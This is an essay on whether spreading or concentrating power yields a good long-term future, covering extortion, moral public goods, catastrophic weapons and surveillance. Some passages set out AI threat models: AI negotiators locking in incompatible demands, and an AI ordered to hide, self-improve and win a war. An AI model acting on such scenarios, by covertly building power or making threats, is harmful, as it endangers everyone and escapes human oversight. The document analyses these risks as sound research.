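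Extortion can also look like trade. If people begin paying farmers to close factory farms, someone could announce plans to build the worst farm imaginable and ask for money to drop them. Nobody could tell whether he would have built it anyway. This is the problem of counterfactual trust again, but now people have an incentive to lie. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that extortion was his "biggest worry" about distributing power widely and relying on trade. He wants a system that allows honest deals without rewarding people for bluffing or for changing their own values to gain leverage. He says working out how to build one remains a substantial project.

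Ord was less worried in 2015. He acknowledged that someone might start eating meat hoping that others would pay him to stop, but thought that if such offers made things worse overall, people would stop making them. That may be too optimistic. Paying to close a particular farm can save the animals on it even if such payments encourage others to build more farms, so each buyer may keep paying. Alice can also make a demand instead of waiting for an offer.

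The formula for representation also applies to extortionists. If one person in 1,000 were willing to threaten others to extort resources, a group of 1,000 independent power-holders would have a 63% chance of including at least one such person. People with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

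### When threats are carried out

If Alice and Bob could read each other's intentions perfectly, Alice would threaten Bob only when he would give in, so she would never have to carry out a threat. In practice, Bob might think she was bluffing, or he might already have committed to never giving in. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a similar failure between two AI systems. Before it can verify what the other has done, each system locks its successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down.

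Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent bargaining from failing. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) points out that AI systems can fail to settle on one of several efficient agreements, especially when each side prefers a different one. An agreement is efficient if no change to it would help one side without hurting the other. Each side may hold out for the agreement it likes best, even if both know that any of these agreements would be better than a fight.

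In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann suggests a way to make such failures less harmful. Bob could give his AI negotiator a "meaningless" extra goal, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of a certain size, and make it as important as preventing cruelty to animals. Alice could then threaten to make the sphere. If the bargaining failed and she carried out her threat, the result would be a useless sphere instead of suffering on a galactic scale.

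This wouldn't weaken Alice's bargaining position, so she would have less reason to object than if Bob committed himself never to pay. But *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) stresses that she must believe the new goal is real. If the negotiator cares equally about both threats, she also has no reason to choose the sphere. Bob could make the negotiator slightly more resistant to threats against animals, but if Alice ignored the sphere anyway, he would have changed how the negotiator responded to the threats that matter. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information as another obstacle, since the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is. Even if everything worked, Bob would still lose ten galaxies whenever he paid.

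### How much value threats could destroy

A future can be bad even if people carry out only a few threats. Suppose they use 1% of all resources to carry out threats in the worst possible way and use the other 99% perfectly. If a unit of bad counts as much as a unit of good, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98% of the best possible. If a unit of bad counts 100 times as much, the future is worth 99 − 100 = −1%, which is worse than an empty universe.

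People might weigh bad outcomes more heavily than good ones because they think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Even someone who gave both equal weight could reach a similar result if extreme suffering took far fewer resources to produce than extreme happiness. Forethought expects threats to cause harm to be more worrying than threats to withhold something good, because threatening harm usually gives the threatener more leverage for the same resources.

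The damage also depends on whether there is a limit to how good a future can be (a bounded view) or whether more resources can always make it better (an unbounded view). On a bounded view, it matters whether people subtract the bads before or after applying the limit. Suppose a future contains a million units of good and 1,000 units of bad, and the limit is 100. If people subtract the bads first, 999,000 units remain, and the future reaches the limit despite the suffering. If they apply the limit to the goods alone, the goods count for only 100. The future is then worth 0 if the bads also stop counting at 100, and −900 if the bads have no limit.

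The next table shows how likely Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is to produce a near-best future, depending on which moral view is correct. The middle column assumes that carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

| Correct moral view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, goods and bads summed together, bads not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
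| Bounded, goods and bads summed together, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, goods and bads summed separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than nothing | Likely |
| Unbounded, bads not weighted heavily | Uncertain | Unlikely without hybrid goods |
| Unbounded, bads weighted heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely without hybrid goods |

They are very unsure which view is correct, so they think it is worth giving up a good deal to prevent threats. They also recommend giving at least a small fraction of all resources to people whose values are easy to satisfy, because that could achieve nearly everything those people want while taking little from anyone else.

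These judgements are based on general reasoning, and the authors say they haven't studied threats in depth. Public research is scarce, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. MacAskill thinks that trade and partial moral agreement make the expected value of the future comfortably more than 1% of what it could be, but he sets aside s-risks, the risks of suffering on a vast scale, and calls this "a big caveat".

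### Whether one ruler would end the problem

If one ruler had secure control of everything, no rival could carry out a threat, so extortion between power-holders would end. Trade between them would end too, so nobody could pay the ruler to change a project that made animals or digital minds suffer as a side effect. The ruler might also inflict, for pleasure or out of indifference, harms that an extorter might only threaten.

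The comparison is therefore between suffering from threats and suffering that a ruler chooses. Herd put the risk of a truly horrible ruler at 1% to 10%. If the risk were 5%, and such a ruler would spend a fifth of all resources on causing suffering, the expected share would be 1%, the same as in the example of threats. But with a ruler, there would be a 95% chance of avoiding this deliberate suffering altogether and a 5% chance of a catastrophe twenty times larger than the one threats would cause.

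A contest to become the sole ruler could also produce threats before anyone won it. If power were split among a handful of rulers, they could still threaten each other, and with so few of them, it would be unlikely that any had the right values. But ten rulers might negotiate a ban on threats more easily than a thousand could.

A democratic world government could enforce such a ban and still leave people free to trade. But its laws would need to separate threats from hard bargaining. Existing laws against blackmail and duress do not rule out every threat that could destroy a great deal of value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as a sign that separating the two may be very hard. They also doubt that everyone would agree to a system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. And a government strong enough to stop Alice from filling a galaxy with suffering could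 also stop a minority from filling one with a kind of bliss that the majority had banned.

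## How many people can pay for what they all value

A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to extreme poverty in distant countries. Each of them gets what they want whoever pays, so each has a reason to let others pay. A group can therefore fail to fund something that all its members would gladly pay for together. Whether the group funds it depends partly on how many people share power and whether they can act jointly.

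### Origins of the idea

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) used this reasoning to explain why private charity might fall short. The sight of poverty distressed him, and he would benefit equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. People might therefore be willing to give only if everyone else did. Public pressure could solve this in a small community, but much less easily in a large, impersonal society. Friedman usually opposed government programmes, but he accepted this as a reason for the state to set a floor under everyone's standard of living. He also warned that a majority might tax an unwilling minority for its own benefit, instead of taxing itself to help an unfortunate few, and he saw no solution except the electorate's self-restraint.

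Hochman and Rodgers's *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969) turned the idea into a formal model. Mutt earns $10,000 a year, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more. Moving some money from Mutt to Jeff can then make both better off, so an economist can recommend it without weighing one person's happiness against another's. With only two people, Mutt would probably just give Jeff the money. With many people in Mutt's position, each may wait for the others to give, which economists call free-riding. In the model, people solve this by choosing to make payment compulsory, as they do with other taxes.

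Christiano (2020) gave the idea its current name in *Moral public goods*. He imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants, in which each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant. Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together, so he cares a million times less about any one peasant. A dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, so a noble values giving a dollar away only a hundredth as much as keeping it (10,000 / 1,000,000). But if a tax takes a dollar from every noble, each loses one dollar and the peasants gain a thousand, which he values ten times as much as the dollar he lost, so every noble would vote for the tax even though none would donate on his own.

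The result depends on the numbers. If there were ten million peasants and everything else stayed the same, the nobles would only break even on the first dollar of tax, so they would have no reason to want a tax.

One reader of *Moral public goods* doubted that real people would support a tax to help the poor but not give voluntarily. The reader argued that some people are more generous than others, so if the average person favours helping the poor, the most generous quarter might already be willing to pay for it. Christiano replied that a noble would have to care far more about peasants to donate than to support the tax, and that the difference is even larger in a country with millions of taxpayers.

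### A model of the future

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) applies this reasoning to people who own distant galaxies they will never visit. A million owners might each have one galaxy and value simulated copies of themselves a thousand times as much as happy civilisations, which they all want to exist. Acting alone, each would fill their galaxy with copies. If they all create happy civilisations instead, each gives up one galaxy of copies for a million galaxies of something a thousandth as valuable, which is a thousandfold gain by their own standards. By comparison, two equal owners with linear values who trade over hybrid goods can at most double what they get.

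The full model has three kinds of spending. "Basics" are things like food and shelter, which matter less the more of them a person has. Private goods are things only their owner values, such as copies of that person. The shared good is something everyone values, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Each person's utility, a measure of how well things go by that person's own standards, is

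u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here x is what the person spends on basics, y is what they spend on private goods, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion.

People spend each dollar where it adds the most utility. An extra dollar on basics adds 1 / (2√x), which falls as x rises, while an extra dollar on private goods always adds 0.025. The two are equal when x is $400, because 1 / (2 × 20) = 0.025. A dollar spent on the shared good adds only 5 × 10⁻¹².

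A dictator who owns everything therefore spends $400 on basics and the rest of the $100 trillion on private goods. The dictator spends nothing on the shared good, because private goods never become less attractive however many the dictator buys.

If 10 billion people have $10,000 each and act separately, each makes the same calculation and spends $400 on basics, $9,600 on private goods, and still nothing on the shared good. Together they spend $4 trillion on basics and $96 trillion on private goods.

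If people can commit to spending the same way, each dollar a person contributes raises $10 billion in total. That $10 billion adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to the person's utility, twice as much as a dollar of private goods. People then spend on basics only until another dollar there adds 0.05, and 1 / (2√x) equals 0.05 when x is $100. So each person spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good.

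| Who controls the $100 trillion | Basics | Private goods | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Everyone prefers the last result to acting separately. Each person's utility is 20 + 240 = 260 when they act separately and 10 + 495 = 505 when they act together.

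### Why both numbers and compulsion matter

In this model, each person values private goods 5 billion times as much as the shared good (0.025 divided by 5 × 10⁻¹²). If N people agree to contribute equally, each dollar a person gives is matched by everyone else, for a total of N dollars, so they will fund the shared good only if there are more than 5 billion of them. Four billion people could coordinate perfectly and still spend nothing on it, because a dollar from each would add only 0.02 to each person's utility, less than the 0.025 they would get by spending that dollar on private goods.

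Nobody knows what the real ratio would be. Forethought thinks a few thousand or a few million is quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. If it were 5,000, a ruling class of slightly more than 5,000 people would already put nearly everything into the shared good, and extending power to the rest of humanity would hardly raise the total. But they would be funding a good that they all value, and everyone else might have chosen a different one.

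Having many people who value the same good is not enough to fund it, because each person would rather let the others pay. If everyone else contributed and one person kept their $10,000, that person's utility would be about 755 instead of 505. Withholding $9,900 from the shared good would lower their utility by only 0.00000005. If everyone did the same, each person's utility would be back at 260.

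A tax removes this option. Someone who would never donate can still vote for a tax, because if it passes, everyone else has to pay too. Forethought therefore favours sharing power widely under one or a few governments that can tax people to fund goods those people vote for. It warns against a libertarian future in which individuals have total control of their resources, and against millions of independent communities with no common tax.

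The model leaves out some drawbacks of taxation because it assumes that everyone values the same good. A real tax would take money even from people who don't care about what it funds, while goods that only a minority wants might get no funding. The model's tax also takes 99% of everything people own. A government able to collect that much would be very powerful, and Friedman warned that concentrated power isn't harmless just because the people who create it have good intentions.

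### Paying without compulsion

People have sometimes funded public goods by charging those who use them. For example, harbour fees may have paid for lighthouses, since ships had to enter the harbour to get the full benefit of the light. This can't work for a moral public good such as ending poverty, because once poverty has ended, everyone who wanted it to end benefits, whether or not they paid.

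Social norms can persuade people to contribute, but Forethought thinks they work best in communities of hundreds or thousands, which may be too small. It was more hopeful about voluntary contracts, since a superintelligence could make deals easier to negotiate, but after examining several designs it concluded that free-riding is surprisingly hard to prevent.

The simplest design is an assurance contract, which commits people to pay only if enough others sign. If everyone has to sign, nobody can free-ride, but a single refusal stops the contract from taking effect. If only 90% have to sign, each person can refuse and hope to be among the 10% who benefit without paying.

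Forethought works through an example with 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as private goods. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1 and the contract spends $900 on the shared good. Everyone then receives a benefit they value at 0.01 × $900 = $9, so a signer gains $8 and a non-signer gains $9. A person's signature helps them only if exactly 899 others sign. If m is the value of the shared good relative to private goods, q is the required fraction and N is the population, people are indifferent between signing and refusing when

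P(exactly qN − 1 others sign) × (mqN − 1) = P(at least qN others sign)

The left side is the chance that a signature decides the outcome, multiplied by the net gain if it does. The right side is the chance of paying $1 for a contract that would have succeeded anyway. The two sides are equal when each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, which gives the contract about a 33% chance of success.

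Larger populations can do better if the gains are enormous. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.1% as much as private goods, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it only 0.001% as much, its chance of success falls to 0.001%, even though each signer would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900 to them.

These results assume that everyone decides at once and signs with the same probability. If the organisers instead named 900 people and required all of them to sign, each would know their signature was essential. But the deal would again collapse if any one of them refused.

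Other designs have similar problems. A contract can pay signers a small reward if it fails, but people can still refuse to sign in the hope that it will succeed without them. Quadratic funding, which matches private donations, needs someone to supply the matching money. Forethought also cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that no voluntary scheme in certain classes can guarantee that everyone contributes to such a good. The proof covers only schemes with a single round, and Forethought spent less time on schemes in which people can see who has already paid.

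Advanced technology could also create a new way to free-ride. If organisers can tell who values a good, they can ask only those people to sign. Someone who expects this could alter their mind to stop valuing the good, so that the organisers leave them out and the others pay. Everyone who values the good has the same incentive, so there may be nobody left to pay. Organisers could promise in advance to include anyone who had ever valued the good, but people might hurry to change their minds before the promise was made. A general tax avoids this problem, because people have to pay it whatever they value.

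### When sharing power doesn't help

The three cases depend on people valuing each additional unit of a private good as much as the last. Such linear preferences may become common once people are very rich. Forethought also gives an argument for valuing the shared good linearly. If the universe already contains far more good than anyone can affect, one person's contribution is too small to make further additions much less valuable.

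But preferences may take other forms. The table below shows how much a society with $1 million would spend on the shared good if one person controlled all the money, and if 100 people had $10,000 each. The amounts are illustrative, but the patterns match what Forethought found.

| Preferences | One ruler | 100 people acting separately | 100 people acting together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private goods gradually lose their appeal (u = √x + 0.005g) | $990,000 | $0 | $999,900 |
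| Private wants end at $1,000, but come first until then | $999,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Everyone gives a fixed 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

In the top row, each person prefers private goods until they have spent $10,000 on themselves. The ruler therefore spends the other $990,000 on the shared good. A hundred people with $10,000 each have nothing left over, so sharing power without coordination eliminates funding for the shared good. With coordination, a dollar from each person buys $100 of the shared good, so they each cut their private spending to $1.

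In the middle row, people value private goods so much that they won't give them up even for a hundredfold multiplier, but each person wants only $1,000 worth. Spreading power then reduces funding for the shared good even when people coordinate, because 100 people buy private goods instead of one. That may not be a loss, because the $99,000 difference goes to people who would otherwise have controlled nothing, and a fair judge of the outcome would count what they gained.

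The bottom row resembles how people give today. When they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others, they rarely give a much larger share of their income. Forethought suggests that they may act as if two negotiators in their head, one interested only in private goods and the other only in shared ones, had agreed on a fixed division. Making the shared good cheaper then doesn't change the division, so neither coordination nor a wider distribution of power has any effect.

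Christiano also doubts that people weigh good and bad consequences as these models assume. Someone who cared about themselves more than 10 million times as much as about a stranger would find almost no donation worthwhile. In a world of billions, someone who favored themselves less than that would value everyone else's combined interests more than 100 times as much as their own, and would become radically generous if given great power. Most people instead give a little, which Christiano compares to chipping in for a local park.

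### What people would choose to fund

A tax to fund shared goods is useful only if people agree about some things but not everything. If they agreed about everything, they would fund these goods without a tax, and if they agreed about nothing, there would be no shared goods to fund. Between these extremes, nearly all spending can end up going to what everyone values, even if each person values it only weakly, so what people have in common matters more than how selfish they are.

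People may have more in common with a small group than with everyone. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a unit of private goods at 1, a unit of benefit to the nation at 0.01, and a unit of the universal good at 0.0001. A billion of the world's 10 billion people share this nationalism. If they contribute one unit each to the nation, the total is worth 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million to the nationalist. If all 10 billion people contribute one unit each to the universal good, the total is worth 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million. The nationalist therefore prefers to join the smaller group. A world tax could still fund the universal good, but nationalists would vote to spend the money on their nation if they could.

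Foreign aid suggests that this preference is common. One reader of *Moral public goods* asked why governments coordinate on pollution, infectious diseases and arms control but do so little together about world poverty. Another pointed to the target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid. The first reader found that aid had fallen as a share of income since 1960 and that the agreements had no visible effect. Perhaps most voters place almost no value on ending poverty abroad. Christiano thought the low level of aid was weak evidence of that, since international coordination usually fails even on goals people care about.

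A shared good can also be worthless or cruel. A majority might agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave vast regions of space empty as nature reserves. If these goods are bad or worthless, people would have done more good by spending the money on themselves. Forethought doubts that such cases would dominate, because most people's values don't directly oppose each other. It also worries about milder mistakes, such as humans funding happy societies of humanlike minds when other kinds of mind could have more joy or freedom for the same resources. Coordination makes any such mistake larger, because it can move nearly everything people own into a single project. It might also make a group easier to extort, since one threat against what they all value would work on everyone.

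### Cooperation without contact

Another idea, now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), could lead even a dictator to fund shared goods. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that a player facing someone who reasons the same way should cooperate, because the other will probably reach the same decision. He called this superrationality. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) extended the argument to beings in parts of the universe that can never affect each other.

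*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) sets out the assumptions behind ECL. The universe must be very large or infinite, with so many civilisations that some contain beings whose decisions resemble ours. Those beings must want different things from us and care about what happens outside their own region, so that both sides can gain. ECL also needs a theory of rational choice under which people count what their decisions reveal about others. Under evidential decision theory, people evaluate a choice by how good the world is likely to be given that they made it, whereas under causal decision theory they consider only what the choice brings about.

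In Forethought's model, a dictator who buys a dollar of private goods learns that similar beings elsewhere are probably buying private goods too. Theirs are worthless to the dictator unless they happen to be exact copies. A dictator who gives a dollar to the shared good learns that similar beings are probably doing the same, and values everything they create. The dictator's dollar therefore has a multiplier of

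(similar beings who value the same shared good) / (similar beings who value the same private goods)

If the multiplier is above 5 billion, the dictator should stop buying private goods and fund the shared good. Even if each being's decision had only a 1% correlation with the dictator's, about 500 billion such beings would be enough, provided none wanted the same private goods. Forethought suggests that the multiplier could exceed 10³⁰.

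If ECL works, it would also end free-riding among the beings it links, because a dictator who kept the money would have to expect the others to keep theirs. Shared goods could then get funding without taxes or widely distributed power, which would remove much of this argument for having many power-holders.

Many philosophers would reject this reasoning because the dictator's dollar causes nothing to happen in other civilisations. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that causal decision theorists would not cooperate in such cases, and that others would be foolish to cooperate with them. Evidential decision makers can cooperate only if they believe they are likely to reach the same decision. The size of the multiplier is also disputed, even within Forethought. Beings who think very much like the dictator may also want very similar things. If so, both the top and the bottom of the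 fraction would grow. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on ECL lists papers up to 2025 but notes that the subject is not currently one of the Center's research priorities.

It is also unclear what the linked beings would fund. A good that appeals to many kinds of alien mind might be more likely to be truly valuable than one that appeals only to humans. But civilisations that practise ECL might share a liking for survival, growth and knowledge only because these are useful for almost any purpose.

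If one person rules, all of this depends on that person's view of rational choice. In Forethought's model, nothing goes to the shared good if the ruler considers only what their actions cause. If many people hold power, those who accept evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) can each contribute their own share to the shared good, even if the rest refuse and no government requires them to contribute.

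## Preventing catastrophe when many can cause one

One person determined to use a weapon that could kill billions might be enough to make everyone unsafe, whereas a fund for the poor can still work if a few people refuse to pay into it. If technology makes such weapons cheap, anyone who can build one has power over everyone else's survival. This is the strongest argument for concentrating power, since fewer power-holders means fewer people who could cause a catastrophe through malice or bad judgement.

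If each of n independent actors has a yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance that at least one power-holder has the right values. The table shows the yearly risk when p is 0.1%.

| Independent actors | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years | Risk in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
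| 1,000 | 63% | 99.995% | Almost 100% |

A thousand actors would each need a yearly risk of about one in a million to be as safe together as the single actor. This comparison assumes that total power doesn't make the single actor more dangerous. A ruler with a yearly risk of 1% would be about as dangerous as ten actors with 0.1% each. The formula also assumes that nobody can stop an attack once it has started.

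### When destruction becomes easy

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have asked other physicists not to publish, but he would have had to tell them the secret to persuade them. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the students it expelled would have wondered why,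 and some would have worked it out. Nobody could have rid the world of glass and metal. Sooner or later, hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would happen.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

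- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have very different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four ways a technology could devastate civilisation, which call for different remedies.

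| What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A few malicious people can cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops people before they act |
| Powerful states gain by striking first | Missiles that can destroy all of an enemy's missiles | A global authority that can bind states |
| Many people each do a little damage for their own benefit | Ordinary emissions that warm the planet by 15°C | A global authority and ordinary law enforcement |
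| An invention has a hidden danger that nobody expects | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before anyone uses it |

Concentrating power doesn't help in the last case, because a sole ruler could make the same miscalculation. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

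Making people kinder would help little against malicious attackers. Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from them by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and if one attacker could destroy civilisation, cutting the number of willing attackers from 1,000 to 500 would make almost no difference to the risk.

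Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extreme prevention might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. Monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom doesn't conclude that the world should build this system, but he warns that it would take years to set up, while a blogger might reveal an easy method of mass destruction overnight.

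### When everyone means well

An actor can cause a disaster without being malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want to do good but disagree about whether a particular action would. Suppose any of twenty countries could cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead. The most optimistic country then decides for everyone. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, as many other people could have done, expecting them to do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

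In the model, each person's estimate of an action's value is V + d, where V is the true value and d is a random error. Suppose V is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the action is good. If any of them can act alone, the chance that somebody does rises with the number of people, an effect called the unilateralist's curse. The chance is about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 97% with twenty.

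Handing the decision to one ruler would reduce the risk to 16%, if the ruler's judgement were as good as everyone else's. A binding majority vote among five people would reduce it to 3%, because at least three of them would have to be wrong. The curse is therefore an argument against letting each person act alone, and for a vote rather than a single ruler. Voting would lose its advantage if all five relied on the same AI adviser and made the same mistake.

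Vetoes create the opposite problem. If the action would do good, with a true value of +1, and any of five people can block it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will mistakenly do so. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

When people can't discuss a decision or vote on it, Bostrom and colleagues recommend that they become more reluctant to act alone. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 1, rather than above 0. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't clearly support such conformity, as Bostrom and colleagues conceded in their 2016 paper. A scientist who exposes a danger that colleagues want to hide is also acting unilaterally. But there have been few occasions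 when one mistaken person could have killed billions, so history is a poor guide to how much caution such occasions would require.

### When competition wears away what people value

Competition could also ruin the future without any sudden disaster. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers digital minds that can copy and redesign themselves. Minds that spend time on play, music or friendship might multiply more slowly than minds that only work. The workers could eventually take over, even if nobody wanted a joyless world. They might even remove whatever made them conscious if it didn't help them compete.

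A small difference in growth rates would be enough. Suppose the workers start with 1% of all resources and their resources grow by 3% a year, while everyone else's grow by 2%. The workers would have about 57% of the total after 500 years and over 99% after 1,000.

Bostrom points out that a singleton could change which kinds of mind spread fastest, for instance by taxing the workers and subsidising everyone else. Many power-holders could agree on the same tax, but each would be tempted to exempt its own workers to grow faster. This competition would be less dangerous if property were secure, because people who grew slowly could keep what they had. Their share of the total would shrink, but they could still live as they liked.

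### AI that can invent weapons

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* applies the case for concentration to superintelligence. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power. An AI that can invent weapons and design better AI could keep increasing its owner's power, so no balance between rivals would last. Herd's examples of possible weapons include nuclear bombs built in basements, tiny assassin drones and redirected asteroids. He doubts people could develop a defence against every such weapon in advance.

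*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an earlier post by Herd, describes this as a one-round prisoner's dilemma with many players. One owner could order an AI to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, and improve itself until it could win a war. Whoever attacked first would probably win. Decent people would hesitate longest, so the winner would tend to be ruthless. Herd thinks a handful of governments with such AI might survive for a while, as nine nuclear states have, but not indefinitely.

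One commenter saw a contradiction in Herd's post. Herd thought the first group with a powerful AI would find it hard to stop others from building their own. But the commenter argued that if the first attacker can win, a well-meaning group should be able to use the same advantage to stop its rivals. Herd replied that such a group might succeed only with great bloodshed, so decent people might put off attacking until someone worse acted.

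Giving most people weaker AI and letting one or a few guardians keep the strongest wouldn't solve the problem because, as Herd points out, guardians who could defeat any attacker could probably defeat everyone else too. The alternative is to monitor every place where someone might build a superweapon or a better AI. As factories and computers shrink and spread underground, underwater and into space, this would require something close to total surveillance. Whoever ran it would have the concentrated power that wide access to AI was supposed to prevent.

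Herd limits this argument to AI that could threaten humanity's survival. He thinks wide access to today's open models probably makes the world safer. He says he would be undecided between concentrating and spreading power if there were no serious risk of AI systems pursuing goals nobody gave them. More groups racing to build superintelligence would mean more chances for that to happen.

### Making defence win

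Defences can keep the risk of catastrophe low even when many actors could attempt an attack. If a thousand actors each had a 0.1% yearly chance of attempting one, and defences stopped 99% of attempts, the yearly chance of at least one successful attack would be about 1%, rather than 63% if every attempt succeeded.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to speed up defensive technology. He calls this d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. Vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software protect people without giving anyone power over others. Bostrom also recommends slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating protective ones, so that the protection arrives first.

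Nuclear weapons show how much can depend on technical details. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, partly because an enemy was unlikely to find every missile submarine. Striking first became less tempting because the other side could retaliate. This made the two rivals safer without a common government. But Bostrom notes that it might not have been possible if submarines had been easy to track.

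Defence also has to work against every kind of weapon. Suppose attackers could choose from twenty kinds, and defenders had an independent 95% chance of developing an adequate defence against each. They would have only a 36% chance of being able to stop all twenty. Bostrom thinks there may never be adequate protection against some weapons, including nuclear ones. Society would need to limit who can build or use those weapons.

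### Restricting dangerous tools

People can share the benefits of a technology without all having direct control of it. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Scientists could still get the DNA they needed, and the companies could refuse to make a dangerous virus.

An AI company could do something similar with a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. It could give the full capabilities only to a small group of testers and train the public version to refuse advanced cyber requests.

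Such limits may not work for long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months. If that gap also applied to cyberattacks, restricting the strongest closed models would give defenders about four months to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities became freely available. Nobody could then recall the copies, so lasting control would also require limits on what other developers release. Restricting access would also concentrate power if a single company chose who got it.

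### Sharing control of surveillance

Monitoring doesn't have to put one person in charge. Bostrom describes a system of "structured transparency" that would operate only with the permission of several independent parties. Each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with names and other details hidden where possible. Herd acknowledges that encryption might let many parties run a global system together, and that AI systems open to public inspection could answer security questions without revealing private information.

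How well this works depends on how many people have to agree. Suppose five officials each have a 95% chance of approving a justified search and a 10% chance of approving an abusive one. If they decide independently, the results are as follows:

| Approval needed | Justified search goes ahead | Abusive search goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One official in sole charge | 95% | 10% |
| Any one of five | Almost 100% | 41% |
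| Any three of five | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 77% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five officials to approve a search stops more attacks and makes abuse harder than leaving the decision to one official. Requiring all five to agree prevents nearly all abuse, but it blocks almost a quarter of justified searches, which could be disastrous if one missed plot could kill billions. Even the best rule fails if one person can appoint all five officials or read the recordings without their approval.

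Building such a surveillance system is dangerous even if nobody plans to use it fully, because a later government could turn it on its own citizens. Bostrom acknowledges this risk but adds that waiting is risky too, because a government that built the system in a panic after an attack had destroyed several cities might include fewer safeguards than one that started in calmer times.

### A limited power to prevent

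A single controller would also be a single point of failure. Bostrom notes that when one state adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it, but if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

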